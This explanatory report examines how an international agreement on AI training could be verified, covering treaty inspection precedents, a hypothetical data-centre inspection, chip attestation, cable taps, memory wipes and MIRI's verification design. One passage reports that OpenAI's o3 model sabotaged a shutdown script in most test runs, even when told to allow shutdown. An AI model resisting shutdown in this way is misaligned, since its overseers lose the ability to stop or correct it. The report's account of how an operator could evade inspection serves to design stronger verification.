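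Interviews can expose people who intend to reveal nothing, because if ten engineers have to tell the same false story, some of them may contradict each other. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list, because an engineer who discusses a training run freely could also give away how it works. They advise against developing better lie detectors for this purpose, since governments could easily abuse them.

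Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without permission. The IAEA has often learned about violations from national agencies, and smaller countries might rely on the United States and China to watch each other. However, an agency may not want to reveal how it knows something, which makes its accusations hard for others to check.

A secret run is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. If each person who knows about a secret run has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is about 94% with 287 people and 18% with 20.

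The 1% figure is invented, and a state would choose people less likely to talk than that. It could also watch them and threaten their families. AI that writes code and runs experiments could reduce the number of people a secret project needs. Baker and colleagues expect that such a project would still need some people, at least to build and maintain the data centres, but those workers may not know which models run there.

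These methods can succeed where inspections fail, as the defection of Saddam's son-in-law did in Iraq, but nobody could have planned on that defection. A government considering an agreement has to judge in advance whether someone would talk. If nobody does for a long time, the other side might be complying, or it might have chosen staff who keep secrets.

### The case against any AI arms control

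Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States should not seek AI arms control agreements at all. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank that published the paper in July, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

They mainly argue that AI is not a class of weapons that states can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. They think an agreement designed for missiles does not fit because countries are competing over computing power, factories, engineers and electricity, which the whole economy needs.

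They also expect an agreement to bind the two sides unequally. American courts would enforce it against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party could ensure that Chinese companies ignored it. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other countries knew about but did not punish. They believe China is behind in both models and chips, so they think even an agreement that slowed everyone equally would help it catch up. A state that secretly broke the rules would also learn more about the forbidden technology than one that obeyed them.

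Instead they want the United States and its allies to deny rivals access to what is hard to replace, such as advanced chips, chipmaking machines and cloud computing. They cite estimates that this advantage could last five to ten years. This approach would not require Chinese cooperation or foreign inspectors in American data centres.

According to a note at the end of the paper, Anthropic's Claude model wrote most of the section containing the argument about counting and capping, and the authors edited it. The ideas came from a conversation between Claude and one of the authors. This does not affect whether the argument is right, but readers may want to check the section's many factual examples against the original reports.

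The argument is strong against rules about how people use AI. Even *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which supports arms control, acknowledges that no method for detecting harmful behaviour in AI systems in advance is comparable to the methods for checking missiles. But inspectors can check a limit on the size of training runs by counting the chips and accounting for their time, without knowing whether the finished model will write legal briefs or fraudulent emails.

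Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on keeping track of chips. They report that men in Singapore faced fraud charges over the destination of servers with restricted chips, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. Stopping this requires knowing where chips go and who rents them, which is much of the information an agreement would need. However, export controls can be worthwhile even if they only slow a rival down, and the United States gives up none of its own AI development when they are evaded. If a rival evaded a cap, the side that obeyed it could fall behind.

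Their warning about unequal enforcement also raises a problem for outside checks. An American company that broke the rules would have to worry about journalists, courts and employees who can speak fairly freely. A Chinese company would have less to fear from all three. If the two countries relied only on outside methods, China would probably learn more about the United States than the reverse. The CIA's 1951 estimate reflected a similar imbalance with the Soviet Union. A sceptic who expects China to cheat therefore has a reason to want any agreement to include deeper inspections.

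Denying chips to China also does nothing about dangerous systems that American companies build. Dodge and Hochberg mention a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They take this as evidence that controlling the spread of the most advanced AI is very important, but still recommend that the United States move as fast as possible.

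### Which agreements could work without inspectors

A more limited agreement might only require states to declare their largest data centres and give notice before very large training runs. This would avoid many of the sceptics' objections. The rules would apply whatever the model is for, and neither side would have to slow down, so a state that complied would not lose its lead. Giving notice would reveal when a new model was likely to appear, but this is much less than inspectors could learn from the contents of a research cluster.

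The United States can watch Chinese data centres by satellite without a treaty, as sceptics could point out, but a declaration gives analysts something to compare the images with. At Ajman, the images were informative partly because Khazna had said what it was building and when. If a state had promised to declare every site above 100 megawatts, finding an undeclared one would be evidence of a violation, which it is not today.

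Checking from outside could give early warning. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten months. Large data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from planning to operation, so a rival might see one long before the site could finish such a run. However, outsiders would see only the capacity for a run, and would need an informant or a truthful declaration to know that one had started.

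A state might avoid building anything so conspicuous. If satellites miss every site with fewer than 10,000 chips, a state could hide a site just below that size from them, and that site could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month and one of 10²⁶ in about ten months. To complete 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, the state would need about eight such sites working together, or three or four if it used the chips more efficiently, as MIRI assumes in its calculations. For 10²⁸ FLOP it would need about 80, or around 30 at the higher efficiency. Hiding and connecting 30 sites would involve many more people and leave many more traces than doing the same with four.

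| Agreement | Could outside checks support it? |
|---|---|
| Declaring data centres above 100 megawatts | Probably, using satellites, permits and supplier records |
| Notice of runs above 10²⁸ FLOP | Partly: the necessary sites would be hard to hide, but only people or records could show that a run had begun |
| A freeze on building very large data centres | Probably for new buildings, but not for faster chips in old ones |
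| A cap on runs at 10²⁵ FLOP or below | No: one site that satellites might miss would be enough |
| A ban on particular kinds of training or military use | No, except when an informant or intelligence agency happens to learn of a violation |

Even the agreements near the top of the table could lead to demands for access. If analysts found a large building that looked like an undeclared data centre, its owner might say it was a cryptocurrency mine. More images would probably not show which it was, but a short visit could. For this reason, MIRI's draft combines satellites and intelligence with inspections of suspected sites. A government that wants to rely on outside checks may therefore still have to decide what a visitor would be allowed to see.

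## Rules that limit what inspectors may see

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state, including a private factory or a military base. These inspections are separate from the routine visits to plants that states have declared. The inspected state cannot refuse, but it can restrict what the inspectors see once they arrive, which diplomats call managed access. The main rules for managed access are in the treaty's Verification Annex, which the US government's Chemical Weapons Convention website reproduces in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

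### How managed access works

Suppose state A suspects that state B is making chemical weapons at a site it has not declared.

1. A sends a request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections. A has to explain its suspicion and supply the information behind it.
2. B learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. None of them can be a citizen of A or B. A may send an observer, but B decides where the observer can go.
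3. A proposes a perimeter around the site, at least 10 metres outside any building. If B objects, it has 24 hours from the landing to propose another perimeter, which must enclose all of A's.
4. B brings the inspectors to the site within 36 hours of their landing. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours later, B's perimeter becomes final.
5. B has to let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their landing. They can stay for 84 hours, or longer if B agrees.

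If B gets the shortest permitted warning and uses every delay, inspectors first enter five days after the warning. For many declared plants the limit is 39 hours, made up of 12 hours' notice, 24 hours to reach the site and three hours for a briefing.

To keep evidence from leaving the site in the meantime, B must start recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the landing, and the inspectors take over when they arrive. They can check departing lorries, but not private cars or people on foot.

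Inside, B can clear papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. It can limit chemical tests to checking whether substances on the treaty's lists are present. B can also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings or rooms to enter rather than visit them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

In return, B has to allow as much access as it can, taking account of its constitution's rules on searches and property. This exception would matter for American data centres, since Lu thinks the Fourth Amendment probably protects customers' encrypted files. Whenever B withholds something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the inspectors' doubt in another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting them look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' report has to describe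 how much access B gave, including anything it refused.

The same site's *General Rules of Verification* describes other restrictions on the inspectors' tools and notes. They can bring only approved equipment, which B may check on arrival. B's staff take any photographs the inspectors ask for, and usually the samples too, while the inspectors watch. B's representatives can attend interviews and object to irrelevant questions. Before leaving, the inspectors give B their preliminary findings in writing and a list of everything they are taking away. After a challenge inspection, B also sees a draft of the final report. It can ask the OPCW not to circulate confidential details, but the OPCW decides.

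### A procedure that no state has used

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and no later request appears to be public. Members worried about violations asked instead for specially arranged missions, in Syria and several other countries. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom formally asked Russia for clarification, a milder step under the same article of the treaty as challenge inspections. Russia replied eight days later, and France followed up in May with a letter, which the OPCW circulated in *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

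States have had suspicions. Cuba, for example, accused the United States of violating the treaty at its Guantánamo Bay base. But an accuser has to reveal some of its evidence and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. Some officials and analysts worried that the procedure would lose its credibility if nobody ever used it. It may still have deterred some cheating, but there is no good way to measure that.

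The lack of requests also means that inspectors have only rehearsed the procedure. The OPCW trains them with role-playing and realistic scenarios, but they cannot learn from an exercise how a government with something to hide would behave. Preparations were also incomplete in May 2025, when 51 of the 193 members had not named the airports or other points where a team could enter, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies it could use.

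Routine inspections have a much better record. The OPCW visits declared industrial plants around the world every year, according to guidance for companies from DESNZ, the British department responsible for the treaty. These visits are good evidence that businesses can tolerate foreign inspectors under agreed limits, but they do little to show that such inspectors would catch a determined cheat.

### Why drug companies resisted

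The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, so in the 1990s its members began to negotiate a protocol that would add them. States would have declared facilities that could make either weapons or peaceful products. Inspectors would have investigated suspected violations and also visited declared facilities that nobody suspected.

*Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) sets out what the American drug industry would accept. Members of PhRMA, the industry's trade association, and of the Federation of American Scientists wrote it together. Both organisations supported declarations and investigations of suspected violations. They disagreed about other visits, which the federation considered essential but the companies thought would endanger their trade secrets and reputations for too little benefit.

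Both also wanted managed access rules almost identical to those for chemical plants, with the site's manager deciding what visitors could see. A manager knows better than a government official which information is secret and how else to answer an inspector's question. This makes sense when the inspectors suspect the government, but in a data centre the manager might be hiding the forbidden run.

Chemical companies had several reasons to be more cooperative. The American chemical industry helped write the managed access rules, and the British government consulted its own industry intensively before the treaty took effect. The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that don't join, so companies could lose business if their government stayed out. Drug companies faced no similar restriction that would have given them a reason to want the biological protocol.

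Chemical and biological inspections also put different secrets at risk. A test for a banned chemical need not reveal how a factory makes its legal products. But a living sample can reproduce, so an inspector who took a few cells of a valuable bacterium might take the whole product. A 1999 bill in Congress, described in a note printed with Klotz and colleagues' article, warned that losing a single strain during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. Model weights are like the bacterium, because one copy is as good as the original. Chips are more like the chemical plant, since an inspector can read a serial number without learning how to make anything.

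Drug companies had also become wary after the State Department mishandled a visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana in February 1994. The visit took place under an agreement between the United States, Britain and Russia. A host can also abuse limits on access, as Russia did under the same agreement. American and British teams that went to Russian biological sites in 1993 and 1994 could not enter the areas they found most suspicious, and the arrangement had collapsed by 1996.

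Drug companies feared inspectors from abroad, some of whom might work for a competitor or a hostile government. They did not object to inspection itself, and their factories already admitted regulators who checked the quality of their products. The scholar J.P. Robinson argued that a plant under regular inspection of this kind could hardly make weapons in secret.

The protocol failed in July 2001, when the United States rejected it. Democracy Now!, an American news programme, had reported in May that a confidential government review recommended rejecting it. The programme named biotechnology and drug companies among the strongest opponents. The Pentagon also demanded limits on inspections of its biodefence sites, the CIA had secret biodefence research to protect, and State Department officials doubted that the inspections would catch violators.

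Managed access probably added to doubts about whether inspections would work, because the companies' demands had weakened them. The same could happen to an AI agreement if operators negotiated such tight limits on access that security officials no longer thought the inspections worthwhile.

Trial inspections could have tested both fears. The 1999 bill called for a series of them, and critics later complained that the government had not done enough. In 2004, three years after the protocol failed, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) was still planning trials and had asked more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to design them (CSIS, 2004). The trials would test whether inspectors could monitor the ban without exposing trade or defence secrets, as an earlier group of industry experts had proposed. Published results are hard to find, so it remains unclear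 whether managed access would have protected a biotechnology company's secrets.

### Inspection quotas and the neutron test

Nuclear treaties also limit the number of visits. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed 18 inspections a year. A quota like this protects the host from constant disruption, while still leaving it unsure where the inspectors will go next.

Quotas suit some AI rules much better than others. If a country declares 50 large data centres and its rival picks 18 at random to inspect each year, each site has a 36% chance of a visit in any one year and about a 74% chance over three years. That might deter an operator from moving chips elsewhere, since the chips would have to stay away for a long time to be useful. But checking the computing time at all 50 sites every 90 days would take about 200 visits a year.

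The neutron test under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty revealed very little beyond whether a missile was the banned type. The banned SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the permitted SS-25 carried one. Warheads give off neutrons, some of which escape through the missile's casing, so three warheads produce a different pattern from one. Inspectors could therefore identify the missile with a neutron detector, without opening it or learning how its warheads worked.

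*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that trained experts could check such measurements independently against an objective standard. The host also could not change the pattern by installing new software. In a data centre, the closest equivalent is probably a chip's serial number, which can show that the chip is present and reveals little else. No reading distinguishes training from inference as clearly.

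### Adapting the rules to a data centre

Most of these rules have an obvious equivalent in a data centre, but each one also makes something easier to hide:

| Rule | What it protects | What it could help to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed routes | Security systems, staff areas, other tenants | Undeclared chips in a room off the route |
| Covered screens and equipment | Code, customers' names, network design | The jobs now running, or empty spaces in a rack |
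| Counting a random sample of racks | The contents of the other racks | Missing chips, if they all come from a few racks |
| Inspectors' devices left outside | Anything a camera or radio could record | Cheating, if the operator supplies false instruments |
| Inspectors from third countries | Secrets that a rival could exploit | Tricks that only an experienced engineer would notice |
| Joint review of notes | Details that inspectors wrote down unnecessarily | Evidence that the operator calls confidential |
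| Penalties for disclosure | What inspectors remember | A violation that an inspector is afraid to report |
| Checking plans during construction | The finished building, which needs less searching | Changes made after the site opens |

The rule about covering equipment needs the most revision. Computers are incidental to the inspection of a chemical plant, so the operator can log them off without defeating its purpose. If a data centre's operator did the same, the inspectors would see only idle machines. An AI agreement would have to specify which displays and records stay available, probably down to individual columns of the usage log.

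Choosing the inspectors is also harder. Under the chemical treaty, a state can reject any proposed inspector in advance without giving a reason, though it cannot remove one from a team after learning of an inspection. Excluding American and Chinese citizens would reduce the risk of spying, but few other countries have many engineers who have run a cluster of 10,000 chips. An intelligence agency can also infiltrate an international team, as UNSCOM's experience in Iraq showed. MIRI's draft treaty instead requires an American and a Chinese inspector to approve each large training run.

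Penalties may not do much to deter inspectors from leaking secrets. Inspectors under the chemical treaty have diplomatic immunity, so the inspected state cannot prosecute one who leaks a secret unless the OPCW's director-general waives that immunity. The host cannot search their papers either. Klotz and colleagues wanted every visitor to sign a confidentiality agreement, with the usual exceptions for information that is already public or that the visitor properly obtained elsewhere. If the secret is a training method only a few lines long, an inspector could plausibly claim to have heard it from someone else.

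Banning inspectors from working for AI companies for some years after they leave might be easier to enforce. It would also make recruitment harder, since inspectors would need skills that AI companies pay very well for. The OPCW generally limits its inspectors to seven years' service. It acknowledges that this makes it difficult to keep enough expertise, and since 2024 it has been able to rehire former inspectors. If an AI inspectorate had the same limit, people who had seen inside several companies' data centres would regularly return to the job market.

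### An imagined visit

A hypothetical agreement requires states to declare their AI chips and bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. A declared site has 10,000 H100s in 250 racks, with five servers in each rack and eight chips in each server. The operator has broken both rules by moving 13 servers, or 104 chips, to a secret site and using the rest for a training run over the limit, which takes about a month.

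The data centre's operator learns of the inspection 39 hours before anyone enters, as the operator of a declared chemical plant might. Its engineers save the partly trained model, stop the run and start an ordinary chatbot service on the same chips. Traces of a banned substance might remain on a chemical plant's pipes, but the chips keep no comparable trace of the training run. If the inspectors stay for the full 84 hours, the operator loses about five days, a tolerable delay for a month-long run.

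The operator also has time to bring the 13 servers back. The chemical treaty's rules would not prevent this, because they are meant to keep evidence from leaving and do not let inspectors search vehicles entering the site. An AI agreement would need to control deliveries as well, perhaps with permanent cameras at the loading bays.

During the briefing, the operator asks to keep the inspectors out of the security control room and a locked hall that it says contains spare parts. The inspectors agree to skip the control room because it is too small to hold enough chips to matter. The hall could hold 1,000 chips, enough for a slow forbidden run, so they ask for another way to check what is inside.

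The operator briefly opens the door, and the inspectors see covered shelves. The meter on the hall's power supply reads close to zero, whereas a thousand H100s would draw about one megawatt. This shows only that no large group of chips is running now, since the operator could have switched them off. The plans they checked during construction are more useful because they show no cooling equipment for the hall, so it probably isn't a hidden cluster unless somebody has altered it since. If the operator had said that the hall held a military customer's chips, neither the plans nor the meter could have shown what those chips were doing.

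The inspectors leave their phones outside and count the chips by reading serial numbers with the operator's scanner. They test the scanner on chips they have brought with known serial numbers, but a scanner that passes could still be programmed to give false readings for particular chips.

Inspectors can be much less likely to find missing chips if they sample whole racks instead of individual chips. A random check of 300 individual chips would very probably find one missing. But if the agreement let inspectors choose eight racks, which hold 320 chips, and all the missing servers came from three racks, they would have only about a 9% chance of choosing one of those three. They would need to check 158 racks to reach 95%. They might notice empty spaces as they walked past the other racks, but not if the operator had covered them.

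A better rule is to open one randomly chosen server in every rack. This has at least a 94% chance of revealing a missing server, however the operator spread the missing servers across the racks. The inspectors open 250 servers, a fifth of the site. At an hour per server, four teams working around the clock could finish in about 63 hours. The operator has to let the inspectors walk past every rack, but most of the equipment stays closed.

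In this case the inspectors find two empty spaces. The operator says the servers are away for repair, but when the inspectors ask to see the servers and the repair company's records, the operator can't produce them.

The inspectors still need to know what the chips did during the past 90 days. The operator offers to search its usage log in front of them and report whether any job exceeded the limit. The search finds no such job, because the operator's engineers recorded the forbidden run as thousands of small jobs for invented customers.

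The inspectors insist on choosing entries themselves, with the customers' names covered. The forbidden run took up about 32% of the site's time. So if they choose ten entries at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its length and size, they are about 98% likely to include a false one. But they probably won't recognise it, because they would have to contact the customer, read the code or rerun the job, and the agreement forbids all three to protect customers.

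Before the inspectors leave, they show their notes to the operator's representatives, who object to a sketch of the network cables. The inspectors agree to destroy it, since it has nothing to do with the violation. The representatives also object to the serial numbers of the missing servers, which they say reveal the company's suppliers. If the operator had a veto, it could remove the only evidence of cheating. Under a rule like the chemical treaty's, the inspectorate would decide. It could keep the numbers in a confidential appendix and report only that the servers were missing.

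The inspectors therefore found the smaller violation but missed the larger one. Stricter limits on notes or routes would have made little difference, because the forbidden run was hidden in the log. The inspectors needed either permission to examine the computing activity behind the log entries or a device that could check the entries without revealing them to anyone.

### Trying it out among allies

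Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes trial inspections of data centres as the last of five steps towards an International AI Agency. National safety institutes would first test new models and work together more closely, and governments would then agree on common standards. The agency would begin by monitoring compliance from a distance, for example by comparing companies' published promises with what they did.

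The trials would cover only the largest clusters. Inspectors might pick chips or racks at random and check whether anyone had tampered with their monitoring features, which would do most of the monitoring between visits. These checks would reveal much less than reading logs, but they depend on chips having reliable monitoring features. Belfield expects the process to be slow. The IAEA, founded in 1957, did not agree on its standard terms for inspections until the early 1970s.

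Only countries that met the agency's standards could import advanced AI chips. This resembles the trade restrictions that gave chemical companies a reason to support inspections. It would not give a country that makes enough of its own chips a reason to meet the standards.

Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of the United States and its allies than include China, partly because of fears about Chinese spying. Trials among allies could still reveal practical problems, such as how long a count takes and how often a covered screen hides something inspectors need. They would provide little evidence about whether rivals would accept the same rules, since an American operator has less to fear from a British inspector than from a Chinese one.

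A trial would be more informative if somebody tried to cheat. The host could secretly remove a known number of servers and invent some log entries. A second team of engineers could pose as inspectors and try to collect as many secrets as the rules allowed. The organisers could then compare how much cheating the real inspectors found with how much the second team learned.

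## Devices that check the work and report only the result

The inspectors on the imagined visit probably picked a false log entry, but they could not tell it was false without reading customers' work. A machine could read the work instead and report only whether the entry was true. Engineers are pursuing this idea mainly through security features inside the AI chips and separate devices attached to the cables around them.

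### Confidential computing

Cloud companies already sell confidential computing to customers who want to run private work on someone else's machines. The same features could show an outsider which program a chip is running, roughly as follows:

1. The maker puts a secret key in each chip at the factory and issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of each program it loads. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the program.
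3. The inspecting party sends a random number. The chip adds its hashes, signs the whole message with its key and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, the operator cannot reuse an old answer.
4. The inspecting party uses the certificate to check the signature, then compares the hashes with a list of approved programs.

Engineers call the signed message an attestation. It shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular program, but reveals nothing about the data the program processed. If the program can only answer questions with one approved model, inspectors may not need to know anything else.

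Most AI software, however, is flexible enough to train or run almost any model, so its hash proves little about what the chip did. Approved software would also have to record its own activity and sign the record. Baker and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem, because an operator might disguise its code or hide where the model and data are. But they think features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method.

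Speed is another advantage. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes a way to audit companies that sell access to language models, reports that protected programs run almost as fast as ordinary ones. A purely mathematical proof that the chip did the work correctly would give a stronger guarantee but require much more computation.

The weakness is that the inspecting party has to trust the chip's maker. A maker that issued a certificate for a fake chip could make any program look approved, and its government might order it to do so. If China relied on attestations from American data centres, it would have to trust Nvidia, an American company. The United States would have the same problem with a Chinese chipmaker.

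China has already shown this kind of distrust. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models* reports that China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Attestation does not require tracking a chip or shutting it off, but a buyer cannot easily confirm that a chip with one hidden capability lacks another. China's inability to check may therefore matter more than whether Nvidia's chips had these features. The episode doesn't show that China would also reject devices it had helped to build.

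Taking a chip apart would not prove that it is free of hidden flaws. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes researchers who hid a flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change added no circuits and was barely detectable even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals would both trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

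People with physical access to the machine have also defeated confidential computing. The inspected party always has that access, so somebody still has to inspect the hardware and guard it afterwards.

### Tapping the cables and re-running a sample

The other approach does not require anyone to trust the AI chips. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme with two main parts, simple monitoring devices in each data centre and a "mutually verified" data centre that can process secrets without revealing them. Put together with similar proposals, it would work like this:

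1. The two sides make sure that a group of chips can communicate with the outside only through certain cables.
2. A network tap on each cable computes hashes of the data passing through. It sends the hashes to the inspecting party, while the operator keeps the data.
3. The operator declares its jobs and matches them to the hashes. For example, it might declare that one set of hashes came from a model's answer to a question and the next from a file download.
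4. The inspecting party picks some of the declared jobs at random.
5. The operator sends the data, code and model for those jobs to the neutral data centre. Computers there check that the data matches the hashes, repeat the work and compare the results.
6. Only a verdict leaves, such as "300 jobs checked, all as declared".

Checking training works the same way, except that the operator saves the model's weights at regular intervals. The neutral data centre starts from one saved copy, repeats the training on the declared data and checks that it arrives at the next copy.

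The hashes serve as cryptographic commitments, so the operator cannot change its data after the inspecting party has the hash. This requires a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Simpler checksums do not meet this requirement. By adjusting a few meaningless characters at the end, the engineering firm Amodo Design produced two payment orders with identical checksums, one for 1,000 and one for 9,000.

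A commitment also has to keep the data secret. If the data could only be "yes" or "no", the inspecting party could hash both words and see which one matched the commitment. The usual solution, which *IMMACULATE* describes, is to add a random number to the data before hashing it.

A tap handles secret data inside the operator's building, so the operator needs to know that it sends out only hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes using a glass splitter to copy the tap's output to both sides. The operator could compute the same hashes from its own data and check them against that output. Both sides can inspect the splitter fairly easily because it is fused glass with no electronics.

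Even when the hashes match, someone could still hide messages in the exact timing of the signals or in the labels on each data packet. A second device therefore rewrites the labels and changes the timing. Both sides generate the random numbers for the new labels through a procedure like a joint coin toss, so neither side can choose them.

Taps are a familiar technology. The German stock exchange used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp its traffic, and telecommunications companies use taps to carry out wiretap orders. None of these companies, however, had to assume that a hostile state had built the device or controlled the building it was in.

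Re-running a job exactly is difficult because chips round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If the neutral data centre accepted results that only nearly matched, an operator could hide information in the differences. Cankaya wants operators to record everything that affects the order, including the type of chip, the software version, how they divided the model among chips and how many requests they processed together. During inference, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment, so the extra record is small. Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic of a small language model in this way, but the program is slow and still needs optimising.

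### How many checks are enough

Suppose 1% of the declared segments of work are false. Each randomly chosen segment then has a 99% chance of being true, so the chance that 300 are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Checking 300 segments therefore gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment.

The number of checks depends on the share of false segments, not on the size of the data centre. The table uses the earlier estimates of how much computing time a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use in a 90-day period, and assumes that the operator declared this time as other work.

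| Share of segments that are false | Example | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | A forbidden run among 100,000 chips | 96% | 99.99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | | 63% | 95% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |
| 0.32% | A forbidden run among a million chips | 27% | 62% | 96% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |

About 1,000 checks every 90 days could therefore expose one falsely declared run in a country with a million chips.

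The size of the neutral data centre depends on how finely the operator divides its work. If a site with 10,000 chips divides 90 days of training into 10,000 segments, re-running 300 of them takes 3% of the original computing, or about 300 chips for 90 days. With 100,000 segments, 30 chips are enough, if the model fits on them. But if the whole site is training one model with a trillion parameters, the operator then has to save at least a terabyte of weights every 78 seconds, or about 100 petabytes in total.

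The arithmetic depends on three assumptions. The operator must commit to all the segments before learning which ones the inspecting party will choose. The segments must also be of similar size, or the inspecting party must give larger ones a proportionally greater chance of selection. Finally, a check must always recognise a false segment. If it recognised only half of them, 300 checks would catch a 1% violation about 78% of the time instead of 95%. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might design code and data specifically to fool a partial re-run, and want researchers to develop tests for this.

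Above all, the log has to be complete, because random checks can confirm only the work that the operator declared. If the chips spent a third of their time on a secret run that was left out of the log, no number of checks would reveal it.

### Finding work that is not in the log

A tap on the data centre's outside connection does not solve this problem, because a training run could take place entirely inside the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* acknowledges that such a tap mainly makes it hard to get the results out. The operator could still try to send them by radio, by sound or through the power cables.

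MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes to block these routes with cheap enclosures, sensors and jamming, along with unannounced inspections. Cankaya thinks that keeping secret transmissions below a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than stopping them completely. At one kilobit a second, sending out a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years, so the connection would be useless for stealing a model. But it could carry about 125 characters of text a second, or well over a million words a day, which is enough to ask a secret model questions and read its answers.

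Taps between the chips would catch more, since chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. They would also have to handle far more traffic without slowing it down. The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (November 2026) cites a recent plan for verifying frontier training, which lists taps that work at full network speed as an open problem. The survey found no published design that commits to the numbers passing between chips during training.

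Power sensors offer a separate check. Baker and colleagues propose estimating how much computing a site did from measurements such as its power use, then comparing the estimate with the total in the log. But nobody yet has a reliable way to predict how much power a given job should use on a given set of chips.

One current project aims to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10%. At a site with 10,000 chips, 10% of capacity over 90 days is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same percentage error would be large enough to hide three such runs. Power sensors could expose a large amount of hidden work, but they cannot rule out a forbidden run at the largest sites.

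Another method is to wipe the chips' memory from time to time. A secret training run has to keep its half-finished model somewhere, so a complete wipe would either destroy the model or force the operator to move it out through a tapped cable. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes how an operator could prove it had erased everything. The inspecting party sends a starting number, and the operator's machine uses it to calculate enough new numbers to fill its whole memory. The inspecting party then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer.

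An operator might try to keep its model and recalculate the missing numbers when asked. Amodo's processor could calculate about 41,000 hashes in a millisecond, so the firm chose a method in which each missing number would take at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate, and the answer would arrive too late.

Amodo tried an early version on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, where it overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory. From further tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, the firm estimates that a wipe would take about 43 minutes on one tray of the newer GB200 system. A weekly wipe would take up less than half a percent of the chips' time. But the estimate leaves out the disks, which slowed to a small fraction of their advertised speed during the test. Including them could raise the time to more than 24 hours, about a seventh of the week.

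The operator also has to wipe all the connected machines at once, or it could move the model from one to another. Amodo expects to leave less than a gigabyte that it cannot overwrite. But if this much remained on each of 1,250 servers, the combined space could hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model.

### MIRI's design for two rivals

Cankaya, who works at MIRI, combines most of these parts in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The design assumes the hardest case, in which each government works with all its companies, the operator's side wants to cheat and the inspecting side wants to steal secrets. Its main properties are as follows:

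- Confidential data never leaves the monitored data centre, not even in encrypted form. The inspecting party receives only hashes and answers in a format that both sides have agreed in advance.
- Operators can add the system to existing AI hardware, in principle with parts that are already on sale.
- No chip has to be trustworthy to both sides. Each side trusts its own chips and checks the other's output.
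- The taps record everything, but the system examines only a random sample later.
- Guards and inspections are a requirement, not an optional extra.

Because of the first property, the sampled work goes to a sealed room inside the inspected site rather than to a shared neutral data centre. The room might need only three racks of computers. The operator trusts one group of computers, the inspecting party trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All three groups receive the same data and repeat the work, and a verdict leaves the room only if their results match.

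AI processors are too complicated for anyone to check fully, so a much simpler device controls each one. The device gives the processor the inputs but not the result the operator claims, so a compromised processor could not fake a match by copying that result.

With this arrangement, the operator doesn't have to send its model to another building, but every inspected site needs its own sealed room, and secrets could escape from each one. Cankaya considers even a few leaked bits potentially serious, because the inspecting party's computers work directly on the model and customers' data. A computer rigged to produce a disagreement could leak one bit by blocking the verdict. The two sides would have to agree on how many blocked verdicts to tolerate.

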